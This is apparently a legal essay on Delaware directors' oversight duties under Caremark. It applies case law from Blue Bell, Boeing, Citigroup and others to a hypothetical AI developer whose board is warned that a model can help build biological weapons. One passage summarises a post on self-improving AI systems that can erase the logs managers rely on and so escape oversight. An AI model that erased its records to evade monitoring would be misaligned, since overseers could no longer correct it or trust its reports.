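In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Strine, writing for a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court, focused mainly on what was missing from the Blue Bell board's records. The complaint alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, did not require managers to report food-safety problems to it, and set aside no regular time to discuss them. It also alleged that managers had received several reports of contamination before the deaths, but nothing in the minutes suggested that they had told the directors. Strine held that these allegations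 supported an inference that the board "failed to implement any system to monitor Blue Bell's food safety performance or compliance" (quoted in Pusey, 2019, *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*).

The directors replied that Blue Bell complied with food regulations and that managers briefed them on the company's operations. Strine rejected both arguments because a government inspector's visit to a factory shows nothing about the board's own efforts, and hardly any board could fail the test if general briefings were enough. He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold only food, so the board had to monitor it and could not leave managers to decide what the directors heard about it. Marchand did not have to prove that any director had received and ignored a particular warning.

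Chancellor McCormick applied the same reasoning in September 2025 to Teligent, a bankrupt New Jersey maker of creams and injectable drugs. The FDA had sent it numerous warning letters about its factories between 2016 and 2021, according to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports allegations that for much of that time Teligent had no board committee responsible for FDA compliance, no procedure for managers to take regulatory problems to the board, and no training to make sure employees knew the basic rules. Managers sometimes told the directors about compliance, but only when they chose to, and McCormick held that this was not a reporting system. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows Chapter 11 administrator's Caremark claims* quotes her calling the allegations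 "about as close to an utter failure" as it gets.

However, she dismissed the claim that Teligent's directors had ignored red flags. Some of the FDA's letters and inspection findings had reached the board, but the complaint suggested that nobody had fully explained to the directors how serious they were. The two claims are hard to prove together, because the worse a board's reporting system is, the harder it is to prove that the directors knew about the danger and disregarded it.

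B. Riley's directors did much better because they had an audit committee that met regularly, external auditors and outside lawyers. The shareholder, Michael Marchner, argued that the system was flawed, and the auditor had found weaknesses in managers' processes for reviewing the value of investments and identifying deals with insiders. Will held that the board still had a monitoring system despite its flaws. On this view, directors are liable if they don't try to monitor the company, but they can meet their duty with a system that works poorly.

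*Marchand* also shows how slowly these cases move. Strine had only assumed that the allegations were true. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) recounts that a committee of Blue Bell's board then investigated, took over the claims and returned them to Marchand's side in 2024, two years after he died. The trial began on 24 February 2026. Blue Bell's vice president of operations testified that the company found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, but that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026).

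That evidence is damaging to the chief executive, but it may help the other directors if he never told them. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court. Vice Chancellor Cook does not appear to have ruled yet.

German and English law set a stricter standard for directors. Section 91(2) of the German Aktiengesetz requires the management board to set up a system that detects threats to the company's existence early, and its members are liable for ordinary carelessness. In 2013 a Munich court ordered a former finance director of Siemens to pay the company €15 million because the company's system for preventing bribery had been inadequate. He later settled for much less. English directors also owe a duty of reasonable care, and the Companies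 Act 2006 prevents a company from excusing them in advance from liability for breaching it. But shareholders in both countries rarely sue directors on the company's behalf, so the stricter duty does not necessarily produce more judgments.

### Boards that heard the news and did nothing

The clearest red-flag case, which concerned Clovis Oncology, came less than four months after *Marchand*. Clovis had no drug on the market, and its future depended on an experimental drug for lung cancer. Under the rules of the drug's clinical trial, a shrinking tumour counted as a success only if a later scan confirmed it. The company's managers also counted unconfirmed results and announced a response rate of about 60%. In November 2015, Clovis published the confirmed rates, which were 28% and 34% depending on the dose, and its shares lost about 70% of their value.

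In *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019), Vice Chancellor Slights let the shareholders' claim proceed because the directors themselves had received reports, through a working reporting system, showing that managers were using unconfirmed results. The directors understood the clinical trial's rules, and the drug was by far the company's most important asset, but on the facts alleged they did nothing to correct the figures. The Supreme Court had just reversed Slights's dismissal of Marchand's suit.

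McDonald's directors also received warnings, but they responded. Shareholders accused them and the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Laster ruled that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, though an officer's duty is normally limited to the part of the business that officer runs. Officers must gather information about their area and report red flags to more senior people or to the board. Laster refused to dismiss the claim against Fairhurst because he was responsible for the treatment of staff and had allegedly harassed employees himself.

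Five weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against the directors. He accepted that they had known about the problem but saw no bad faith, because they had worked with managers on new policies and training. The suit against Fairhurst then failed too, because the board faced no serious risk of liability and could therefore decide for itself whether to sue him.

In the Teligent case, McCormick applied the officers' duty according to each executive's job. She allowed claims to proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who were responsible for FDA compliance and allegedly did not report known problems to the board. She dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer, whose job did not include FDA compliance. At an AI company, a head of safety who suppressed the researcher's result would be in much the same position as Teligent's chief scientific officer.

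Shareholders of Meta, which owns Facebook, came closest to a judgment against the directors of a large listed company. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and in 2019 Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty to the Federal Trade Commission for breaking an earlier privacy agreement. The shareholders sought $8 billion, arguing that the directors had let the company violate that agreement and had protected its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from the consequences. The trial began on 16 July 2025 and was perhaps the first in Delaware of an oversight claim involving a public company's director, according to an entry by Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page.

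The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Bloomberg Law puts the settlement at $190 million, less than 2.5% of the claim. It also reports a similar $111 million settlement by Cencora, a drug distributor whose directors had allegedly ignored suspiciously large shipments of opioids. These are large sums for a claim that shareholders almost never win, and they suggest that directors fear a trial once a case has survived dismissal. But a settlement leaves no ruling on what the directors knew, so there is still little law on what proves bad faith at trial.

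### When a warning becomes a red flag

To decide whether a worrying message is a red flag, Delaware judges look at who received it, how specific it was, how closely it matched the harm that followed, and what the directors did next. The B. Riley case touches on all four factors.

In 2023 the bank B. Riley invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a deal to take Franchise Group, an owner of retail chains, private. Franchise Group's head, Brian Kahn, was a friend of the bank's founder, Bryant Riley. Months after the deal closed, news reports linked Kahn to a fraud at Prophecy, an investment firm. Franchise Group later went bankrupt, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million. Marchner argued that the directors had ignored several red flags, including falling financial projections and downgrades of Franchise Group's debt.

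The plaintiff alleged that the directors on the audit committee "should have" noticed that the projections were out of date. Will held that this was not enough, because a plaintiff has to plead specific facts showing that directors actually knew of misconduct. A warning is therefore a red flag only for the directors who receive it. The researcher's email is a red flag for the outside director who read it, but not for the six directors who never received it, even if a court imputes knowledge of the email to the company.

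A warning that reaches every director may still be too vague. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* quotes an August 2026 ruling in favour of Boeing's directors, under which the danger must be "so clear that to ignore it implies a conscious disregard of duty". The researcher's message would be more likely to meet this standard if it identified the model version, described what the model did and gave the company's planned release date. A line on page 60 of a quarterly safety report, coloured amber like thirty others, would probably not meet it.

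Will held that a red flag must also point to unlawful conduct, and called falling projections and debt downgrades ordinary business risks. Directors may take legal business risks, even ones that later look foolish. This limit could matter a great deal to an AI company, because its most dangerous product may be legal to sell.

Directors have some room to judge what the law requires. In October 2026 Vice Chancellor Fioravanti dismissed a suit against the directors of Illumina, a biotechnology company that had completed a merger despite an order from the European Commission to wait. The Commission fined Illumina about €432 million, but Europe's highest court then held that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the deal. Lawyers had advised Illumina's board extensively, and Fioravanti called its decision "an exercise in business judgment in the face of uncertain regulatory risk", according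 to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026). The shareholders accused the directors of knowingly breaking the law, which is a separate form of bad faith from poor oversight. But a board accused of poor oversight could defend itself in the same way if it had taken legal advice about a red flag.

Marchner's weakest point was the link between his warnings and the harm. His warnings concerned Franchise Group's finances, but the fraud happened at Prophecy, a company B. Riley's directors had no duty to monitor. An AI company's directors could draw the same distinction if the researcher had warned them about biological weapons and somebody then used the model to attack a power grid. The distinction would be harder to draw if the attacker instead used a newer version of the model to make a biological weapon. The directors would say that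 the test concerned an older product, and the shareholder would ask whether anyone had checked that the newer one was safer.

The directors' response to a warning is often decisive. When Prophecy's co-founder pleaded guilty in November 2023, B. Riley's audit committee asked its usual law firm to investigate the bank's links with Kahn. The bank's auditor was uneasy because that firm already worked for the company, so the committee hired a second. Neither firm found misconduct by the bank's staff. Marchner doubted that either was independent, but Will held that two investigations ruled out any reasonable inference of bad faith. She repeated from an earlier opinion that claims which "quibble with the timing or success of corrective action necessarily fail".

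A board can therefore satisfy the law fairly easily once it takes a warning seriously. If the seven directors ask for a second test, hear from the researcher and the head of safety, and then approve the release because they trust the second result, a shareholder would struggle to show bad faith even if the decision proves catastrophic. The shareholder has a much better case if the directors leave the first result off the agenda for three meetings or order an inquiry they know is a sham.

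### Counting to four

A good claim against one director can still fail if most of the board could judge it impartially. A shareholder who brings a derivative suit without first asking the board to sue has to show demand futility, which means that at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially. That requires four directors on a board of seven, or three on a board of six.

The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test in *United Food v. Zuckerberg* (2021), an earlier case about Facebook. The judge goes through the board one director at a time and asks whether that director:

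- received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct;
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it;
- lacks independence from somebody who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

A yes to any of these questions disqualifies the director. The shareholder has to support each yes with specific facts. If the charter has an exculpation provision, a "substantial likelihood of liability" for damages means likely liability for bad faith or disloyalty. Assuming the shareholder has the facts, the results for the example company are as follows.

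| What happened | Directors who cannot judge | Can the shareholder sue without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| One outside director ignored the email | 1 | No |
| The chief executive hid the result, and two executives who report to him are also directors | 3 | No |
| The same, and one outside director owes the chief executive her career | 4 | Yes |
| Four directors read a board paper on the result and ignored it, and three never saw it | 4 | Yes |
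| All seven read the paper and ignored it | 7 | Yes |

The events at B. Riley resemble the first row. Randall Paulson, an outside director, had joined the bank's meetings with Franchise Group. On 5 May 2023, Franchise Group shared new projections showing a fall of nearly 30% in its expected earnings for the year. Three days later, Riley presented the deal to the board using figures from January. Paulson did not mention the new projections, though according to Marchner he must have known that the January figures were out of date. The directors approved the deal the next day.

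The board had nine members, so Marchner needed five who could not judge the claim impartially. The defendants did not dispute three of them for this purpose: Riley, his co-chief executive and one outside director. Marchner needed two more, but Will concluded that five of the other six could judge the claim impartially. She did not assess the independence of the sixth, Paulson, because even with him Marchner would have had only four. Whether one director had kept important information from the board therefore did not affect the result.

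The exception for directors who lack independence helps a shareholder most when the person at risk of liability is powerful, such as a chief executive or founder, because several directors may depend on that person. Few directors depend on an outside colleague. Executives who report to the chief executive usually count as dependent on him because he can influence their pay and dismiss them. The shareholder needs stronger facts to show that an outside director lacks independence. Will rejected ordinary directors' fees, old business dealings and general social ties as grounds for finding a lack of independence, and referred to a "heavy presumption" that directors are independent.

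In *Marchand*, a director's long ties to the chief executive's family overcame that presumption. In the claim against Blue Bell's managers, Slights had found the shareholder one director short of the eight he needed, according to Willkie (2019). The Supreme Court counted W.J. Rankin as the eighth. Rankin had started at Blue Bell as an assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to chief financial officer over 28 years, and the family had helped raise money for a college building named after him. Slights had thought him independent because he once voted against the chief executive on board leadership. Strine replied that voting against a friend on such a matter is much easier than deciding to sue him.

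Courts count the directors in office when the shareholder sues. Suppose all seven directors ignored the board paper, and after the attack four resigned and the company replaced them. Only three of the seven current directors would be at risk of liability, so the shareholder would first have to ask the new board to sue. By asking, a shareholder usually accepts that the board can judge the request impartially. If the board refuses, the business judgment rule protects the refusal unless the shareholder shows that the board acted in bad faith or without informing itself.

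These obstacles disappear if the company sues its own directors, which is most likely after it goes bankrupt. In the Teligent case, an administrator appointed under the bankruptcy plan brought the claims for the company itself, so he did not have to show demand futility. His claims only had to be reasonably conceivable, which is an easier test. An AI company could quite possibly go bankrupt after a catastrophe if its insurance was inadequate. Its administrator could then sue the one director who ignored the email, without having to show that other directors were also compromised, and would already have the company's copy of the message.

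### What shareholders can read before they sue

A shareholder of a company that is still in business needs specific facts before suing, because a court will not order the directors to hand over documents until the claim survives a motion to dismiss. Section 220 of Delaware's company statute partly solves this problem by letting shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The plaintiff in Marchand used board minutes obtained this way to show that Blue Bell's directors never regularly discussed food safety.

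Until 2025 the statute referred to the company's "books and records" without defining them. Judges usually started with formal board documents, but they could order more if the shareholder needed it. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir Technologies* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court gave a shareholder access to emails because Palantir had carried out some of the business in question by email and had few formal records of it.

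In March 2025 the state's legislature replaced this flexibility with a closed list. Bloomberg Law describes the change as a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims and to some well-known companies' decisions to leave Delaware. The current text, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, lists nine kinds of document. Most are formal papers such as the charter, by-laws and annual accounts. The important ones for a safety claim are:

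- minutes of meetings of the board and its committees, and records of their actions;
- materials provided to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken" by it;
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

The researcher's email to one outside director appears to fall outside all nine, because one director is not the board and the email was not connected to anything the board was deciding. A shareholder might argue otherwise if the director was the sole member of a committee considering the model's release, but that would be unusual.

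The shareholder can inspect the email if the director forwards it to the company secretary, who includes it in the papers for the meeting that approves the release. The shareholder can also inspect the minutes of that meeting, although the company may black out passages not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose. A director who wants shareholders to be able to find the warning should therefore ask for it to go into the board's papers.

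A shareholder's right to obtain the paper is less certain if the board receives it and does nothing. The list covers materials connected with "actions taken", and the statute does not specify whether noting a report is an action. The company could argue that the board took no action connected with the paper, which would make the paper harder to obtain precisely when the board had ignored it. The shareholder would reply that the board took some related action at the same meeting, such as approving the launch budget. Either way, the minutes are on the list, and a single line recording that the directors received a report on biological weapons would be valuable evidence.

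The amended section has two exceptions. If a company has no minutes of a board meeting, the court may order it to produce their functional equivalent, so directors who approved a release in a group chat might have to disclose the chat. This exception does not cover missing board papers. The court may also order a company to produce other specific records, but only if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary and essential.

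A shareholder who does not know the email exists can hardly meet that standard. The shareholder has a better chance if the researcher has said publicly whom they warned and when, because the shareholder can then identify a specific message and explain why the minutes are no substitute for it.

The new list is less of an obstacle to a claim that the board had no reporting system at all. If three years of minutes contain no discussion of dangerous capabilities, that absence supports the claim, as a similar gap did in the Blue Bell case, and the shareholder doesn't need anyone's private email. The narrower records mainly protect a director who received a warning individually and didn't pass it on.

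Inspection can also help the directors. A company may require a shareholder who receives records to treat everything in them as part of any later complaint, so the shareholder cannot quote one damaging sentence and leave out the rest. B. Riley produced its documents on this condition, and its lawyers used the minutes to show how the board had responded to the news about Kahn.

The amendment does not affect ordinary disclosure in other lawsuits. Survivors who sue the AI company in California might obtain the email there, and if it became public, a shareholder could use it in Delaware. But the shareholder would have to say exactly what each director knew. Marchner had copied vague allegations from a securities suit against B. Riley, and Will gave them no weight because they did not explain what the individual directors had done.

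## Whether the duty to monitor covers catastrophic AI risk

Apparently nobody has yet won or lost an oversight claim in Delaware over the dangers of AI, though shareholders have brought such claims over contaminated ice cream, a failed cancer drug and a bank's bad investment. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), lawyers at WilmerHale, made this point on 14 May in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. According to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, lawyers at another firm, Akerman, wrote more cautiously in June that there were still no "final" Delaware decisions, which leaves room for a case that a judge has allowed to proceed. No ruling of either kind seems to have followed. The Delaware decisions of August and October 2026 on directors' duties at Boeing and Illumina concerned an aircraft door and a merger.

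Whether the duty covers catastrophic AI risk therefore depends on how far judges will extend cases about other dangers.

### Using AI to monitor and monitoring AI

Much of the recent scholarship on AI and oversight concerns companies' use of AI for internal monitoring, not catastrophic risk from AI. Companies increasingly use AI to screen transactions, look for fraud and sort employees' complaints, so software influences which problems the directors hear about. Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, argues that this changes how directors prove their good faith but not the legal standard. Directors are still liable only for bad faith, and they cannot have consciously ignored a warning that the software never produced. In Matera's view, a board that relies on such a system should know where the company uses it, make a manager responsible for it, and check periodically whether it works.

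*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, also describes red flags about the monitoring system itself, such as falling alert rates and whistleblower complaints that contradict the software. Suppose the company in the example uses an AI model to read its test logs and alert the board to dangerous results, and the model reports nothing unusual in the week of the researcher's email. The director then learns about the weapons result from the email, and also learns that the alert system missed it.

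Other work from 2026 also concerns companies that use AI rather than develop it. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) points out that public companies have minimum rules for audit committees but none for AI, so directors cannot be fully confident they have done enough. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the law in several common-law countries, mainly out of concern for employees who may lose their jobs, and expressly excludes the directors of leading AI developers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) comes closer, suggesting that the board of a company that runs largely on AI agents may be in the position of Blue Bell's directors if the agents' risks are central to the business and no system brings those risks to the board.

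A frontier developer's board also has to consider how the product could harm people who have never used it. Far fewer authors appear to have applied the duty of oversight to that danger.

### Why safety could be mission-critical for an AI developer

The argument for coverage starts from *Marchand*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court expected the directors of a company that sold only ice cream to monitor food safety themselves. A developer that sells access to a few models similarly depends on their safety, because one attack could bring lawsuits, a government order to withdraw the models and the loss of most customers. A developer would also find it hard to argue in court that the danger was peripheral after describing it to investors at length, as Anthropic did in its registration statement.

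Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026), a post about self-improving AI systems, calls their safety "a plausible candidate" for the same treatment as food safety, but acknowledges that no court has yet agreed. It also answers an objection Google might raise, that AI is only one of its many businesses. If one self-improving system supports ten products, a failure could damage all ten at once, so a diversified company may be more exposed than one with a single product.

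The post uses "self-improvement" to mean that a system can make lasting changes to its own code or training, that each change makes it better at making the next, and that people review few of the changes. Unless engineers keep permanent logs, such a system can gradually erase the records that managers need to explain what it did, leaving them with nothing to report to the board. The post argues that this failure is deliberate, because a company saves money by choosing to leave out logs and human approval.

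That last step is doubtful. Companies routinely spend less on monitoring than they could, and the post accepts that courts defer to a board's choice among reasonable monitoring systems. Its argument is more convincing in the narrower case it considers best for a shareholder, where the directors approved a particular design after being told it would make the system impossible to monitor.

Delaware judges have already applied the duty to monitor in cases of physical harm. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Zurn let a claim against Boeing's directors proceed because the board allegedly had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. In January 2026 Chancellor McCormick refused to dismiss claims against some directors and officers of eXp World Holdings who had allegedly ignored reports of sexual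 assault, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*.

But the earlier cases concerned ice cream factories, which regulators inspect; aircraft, which they certify; and sexual assault, which is a crime. Stanford Law School's post concedes that *Marchand* arose from an immediate physical danger in a regulated industry, and that Delaware judges have not automatically extended it to software.

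The Harvard University post *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* argues that the duty can cover a risk outside any binding law if the company relies heavily on the part of the business concerned, the risk is widespread, and voluntary standards call for action. A frontier developer seems to meet all three conditions. However, the decision that the post cites for this category offers weak support, because the court dismissed the oversight claim in that case, which concerned the SolarWinds cyberattack.

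### Business risk and lawbreaking

The best-known authority against coverage is a case that Citigroup's shareholders brought over subprime mortgages, which American lenders had made to people with poor credit. Citigroup had an alleged $55 billion of exposure to these loans, and in January 2008 it announced a further write-down of $18.1 billion for a single quarter. The shareholders accused the directors of ignoring red flags, including the bankruptcy of other lenders, the downgrading of mortgage bonds and a 2005 newspaper column in which the economist Paul Krugman saw signs of a housing bubble.

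Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claims in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). He observed that such claims usually concern employees who break the law, but these shareholders complained that the directors had misjudged a business risk. He thought a judge looking back could hardly distinguish a bad decision from bad luck, because a sensible investment with a small chance of a huge loss will sometimes produce that loss. If directors had to pay for every such loss, they would stop taking the risks that earn investors their returns.

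A developer's lawyers could make almost the same argument about releasing a model. They could say that the directors knew of a small chance of disaster, weighed it against the benefits and were unlucky. They could add that, if no law prohibited the release, the researcher's email described only a business risk.

Chandler did not rule out such claims completely. He wrote that shareholders might succeed "under some set of facts", and that a director who consciously disregards an obligation to be reasonably informed about the company's risks acts in bad faith. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) says the decision acknowledged a duty to oversee business risk for the first time but made it extraordinarily difficult to enforce. Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* summarises the ruling as one about "ordinary business risks", which would not include mass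 death, but "ordinary" is the law firm's word rather than Chandler's.

The facts also favoured Citigroup's directors. The bank's audit and risk committee met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007, and the shareholders did not dispute that the bank had procedures for monitoring risk. The directors of an AI developer could not rely on this part of the ruling if they had no process for hearing about dangerous test results.

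The red flags in Citigroup were mostly public news about the whole market. An AI company's equivalent would be a famous scientist's warning that AI could kill everyone. A shareholder could not easily prove bad faith by showing that a director had read it. The researcher's email was private and reported what the company's own model had done, so it is much better evidence. But Chandler, like Will in the B. Riley case, wanted red flags to point to possible misconduct, and releasing a dangerous model may be lawful.

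In Citigroup, Chancellor Chandler described risk as the chance that an investment's return will differ from what was expected. This is the part of his reasoning that fits catastrophe least well. The shareholders who bore the losses on mortgage bonds would also have received any profits, but people killed by a biological weapon made with an AI model's help would not have invested in the model. That is a good reason for the law to protect them, though not necessarily through a duty that directors owe to shareholders.

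The distinction between business risk and lawbreaking still matters. In the August 2026 Boeing case, Mondaq reports, the court repeated that directors use their judgement in managing business risks but have no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations. Whether the email is a red flag may therefore depend less on how dangerous the model is than on what safety law requires. If a statute requires the company to assess whether its models can help with weapons, and the directors know that management skipped the assessment, a shareholder has a fairly conventional claim. Without the statute, the same email might describe only a business risk. It is unclear whether the general duty of reasonable care towards strangers, on which negligence claims depend, counts as a clear legal obligation.

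Where a statute does apply, directors cannot defend a deliberate breach by showing that it was profitable. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), which followed a coal mine explosion that killed 29 people, the future Chief Justice Strine reasoned that directors may not knowingly make a company seek profit by breaking the law. Illumina's shareholders made this kind of claim, and Robert Rhee's *A Theory of Corporate Bad Faith* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, October 2026) lists it alongside intentional misconduct, failures of oversight and corporate waste. A shareholder might therefore have a claim over a deliberately unlawful release even if the court found nothing wrong with the board's monitoring.

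Stanford Law School's post advises a company's general counsel to present the safety of self-improving AI to the board as a matter of compliance and safety, not as a business risk. That would make it harder for directors to dismiss a warning. But the post notes that directors who treat the subject as an efficiency project are harder to sue, so a lawyer who cared only about protecting them would have a reason to do the opposite. The label might not decide the case anyway, since Chandler looked past the Citigroup shareholders' language about red flags to their underlying complaint, and another judge could look past the title of a board paper.

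### Proving bad faith at a company with a safety programme

Even where the duty clearly covers a danger, directors are seldom liable. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 at about 15,000 feet over Portland, Oregon, injuring several people. Workers had removed its bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags, including reports about suppliers, inexperienced workers and poor quality control.

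Zurn, who had allowed the claim over the two crashes, dismissed this one in August 2026. After the crashes Boeing had expanded its safety reporting to the board, and she held that the directors had used their business judgement in responding to what they heard. According to Mondaq, she described the complaint as containing "ninety-five pages of allegations" about routine reports, presentations and updates. These details arguably helped the directors by showing that information was reaching the board.

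A developer with a testing programme and regular safety reports to its board would resemble Boeing after its reforms more than Blue Bell. Its shareholders would therefore need to show that the whole board received a specific warning, such as a forwarded copy of the researcher's email.

The directors might reply that they did not know how to interpret the result. Bongiorno and colleagues note that it is often hard to understand why an AI system behaves as it does, which complicates monitoring and makes failures harder to diagnose. Directors can therefore honestly disagree about whether one alarming answer shows that the system can actually help with weapons.

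According to Stanford Law School's post, a board that heard about California's SB 53 and ignored it has a bad-faith problem, while a board whose lawyers never mentioned the statute has only a governance problem. Requiring proof of knowledge may therefore favor boards that avoid learning about risks. *Marchand* reduces this advantage, because directors can also be liable if they make no effort to learn about a central risk.

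The post recommends that the board ask management for a single set of papers on each self-improving system. These would explain how the system works, what it logs, which changes need a person's approval, what the company would do in an emergency, and how the company is complying with SB 53. The papers would be good evidence that the directors were trying to do their job. They would also record what the directors knew, which a shareholder could use against them if the board then did nothing.

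Based on existing cases, a Delaware court would quite likely expect a frontier developer's board to have some system for learning about dangerous capabilities. The court would be much less likely to hold directors liable for lawfully releasing a model after they had considered the danger.

### Harm to people outside the company

The duty of oversight also protects the company and its shareholders, not the public. Any damages go to the company, so the victims of the attack receive none of them.

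James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to persuade a court to take a wider view of directors' duties. He argued that most shareholders own parts of many companies, so Meta's directors should not increase its profits at the expense of the wider economy. He relied partly on news reports that Meta's internal research linked heavier Instagram use to worse body image in one in three teenage girls. He also complained that Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021, compared with the $5 billion of safety spending its board had highlighted.

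In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of the rest of their portfolios. He took seriously the harm companies impose on others, but thought regulation could deal with it more effectively than company law.

However, Laster also wrote that directors "can and should consider" effects on society when deciding what will make the company valuable in the long run. A company that profoundly harms the economy may become a pariah, and its shareholders will suffer too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agreed that the law does not compel a board to reduce harm to outsiders, but raised the concern that Laster's broad wording might cast doubt on the board's freedom to do so.

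An example with invented figures shows how much harm a board could leave out. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But shareholders can lose only their investment, which is worth $100 billion, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion. The remaining expected harm, at least $9 billion, falls on people outside the company.

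If engineers could remove the danger completely before release, whether the work was worth its cost would depend on whose losses the board counted.

| Cost of removing the danger | Worth it for the company's shareholders? | Worth it for everyone together? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $3 billion | No | Yes |
| $12 billion | No | No |

The comparison with ice cream fails at this scale. Dirty factories also put Blue Bell's shareholders at risk of heavy losses, because the recall nearly bankrupted the company. But once a disaster is large enough to destroy the company, a larger one would not increase the shareholders' losses.

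The real gap could be wider or narrower. The company might pay nothing if investigators never discovered which model had helped the attacker, and insurance might cover part of the harm. But shareholders of a more valuable company have more to lose. If the company were worth $500 billion, their maximum expected loss would be $5 billion.

McRitchie's theory would have closed part of the gap. Suppose a fifth of the $900 billion that the company could not pay, or $180 billion, fell on other companies the same shareholders owned. A 1% chance of that loss would raise the shareholders' expected loss from $1 billion to $2.8 billion. They would then gain from a safeguard costing $2 billion, but still not from one costing $3 billion. Laster also cited work by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock on a drawback of this approach. Investors who own every competitor in an industry may profit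 if all of them produce less and charge more, which harms the public.

Regulation can close the gap only if regulators know what the companies are doing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers as highly opaque about their safety practices, so that the companies or evaluators they hire do most of the checking. Strine had argued for years that regulation was the right answer to such harm, but Laster noted that Strine has become more sympathetic to changing company law since leaving the bench, partly because a wealthy elite uses corporate power to weaken the political process.

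The example describes the shareholders' financial interest, not what the law allows. The directors could still buy the $3 billion safeguard because they thought the company's reputation depended on it, and the business judgement rule would very probably protect them. But a shareholder could hardly force them to buy it, because the duty of oversight does not require directors to choose the safeguard that is best for everyone.

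### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter.

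People at risk from a biological weapon are clearly among those affected, so the directors in the example would have to consider the $9 billion of expected harm to outsiders. They could buy the $3 billion safeguard without having to explain how it would make shareholders richer.

They could also decide not to buy it. The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should receive. Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read the researcher's email, discussed it properly and released the model to keep up with a competitor would have a good chance of meeting that test.

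This protection applies only to decisions. If all seven directors received the email and ignored it, they made no decision about the test result. If the warned director hid the email from the other six and they voted for release, a shareholder could argue that the decision was uninformed. The protection also does not cover a director with a conflict of interest, but owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict under section 365(c). That helps founders and executives whose wealth depends on the company's success.

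Section 365(c) also makes damages unlikely. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests is not treated as disloyal or acting in bad faith for the purposes of exculpation. So at a company with an exculpation provision, a shareholder could ask a court to order the board to reconsider, but could not ordinarily recover damages from the directors.

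None of these provisions removes the ordinary duty of oversight. Directors who ignored the email might argue that they had merely failed to balance interests, which could not be bad faith. The shareholder would answer that the claim concerned damage to the company itself. The shareholder could also cite the company's public purpose. Anthropic pledges in its regulatory filings to pursue humanity's long-term benefit by developing advanced AI responsibly, so catastrophic risk is arguably central to the company by its own account. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on either argument.

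The public cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under section 365(b), the public benefit provisions do not give directors a duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. The victims of an attack therefore cannot sue the directors for giving the victims' safety too little weight.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation need a minimum stake to sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. H2O, a collection of free legal casebooks, contrasts this with an ordinary company, where a shareholder can bring a derivative suit with a single share. At a private company worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs would need shares worth $2 billion. If the company were listed at the same value, they would need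 only $2 million, or 0.002% of the company. Many AI employees receive shares as part of their pay, so a small group of worried researchers could plausibly reach the lower figure. The minimum applies to suits over balancing, so it should not prevent a smaller shareholder from bringing an ordinary oversight claim.

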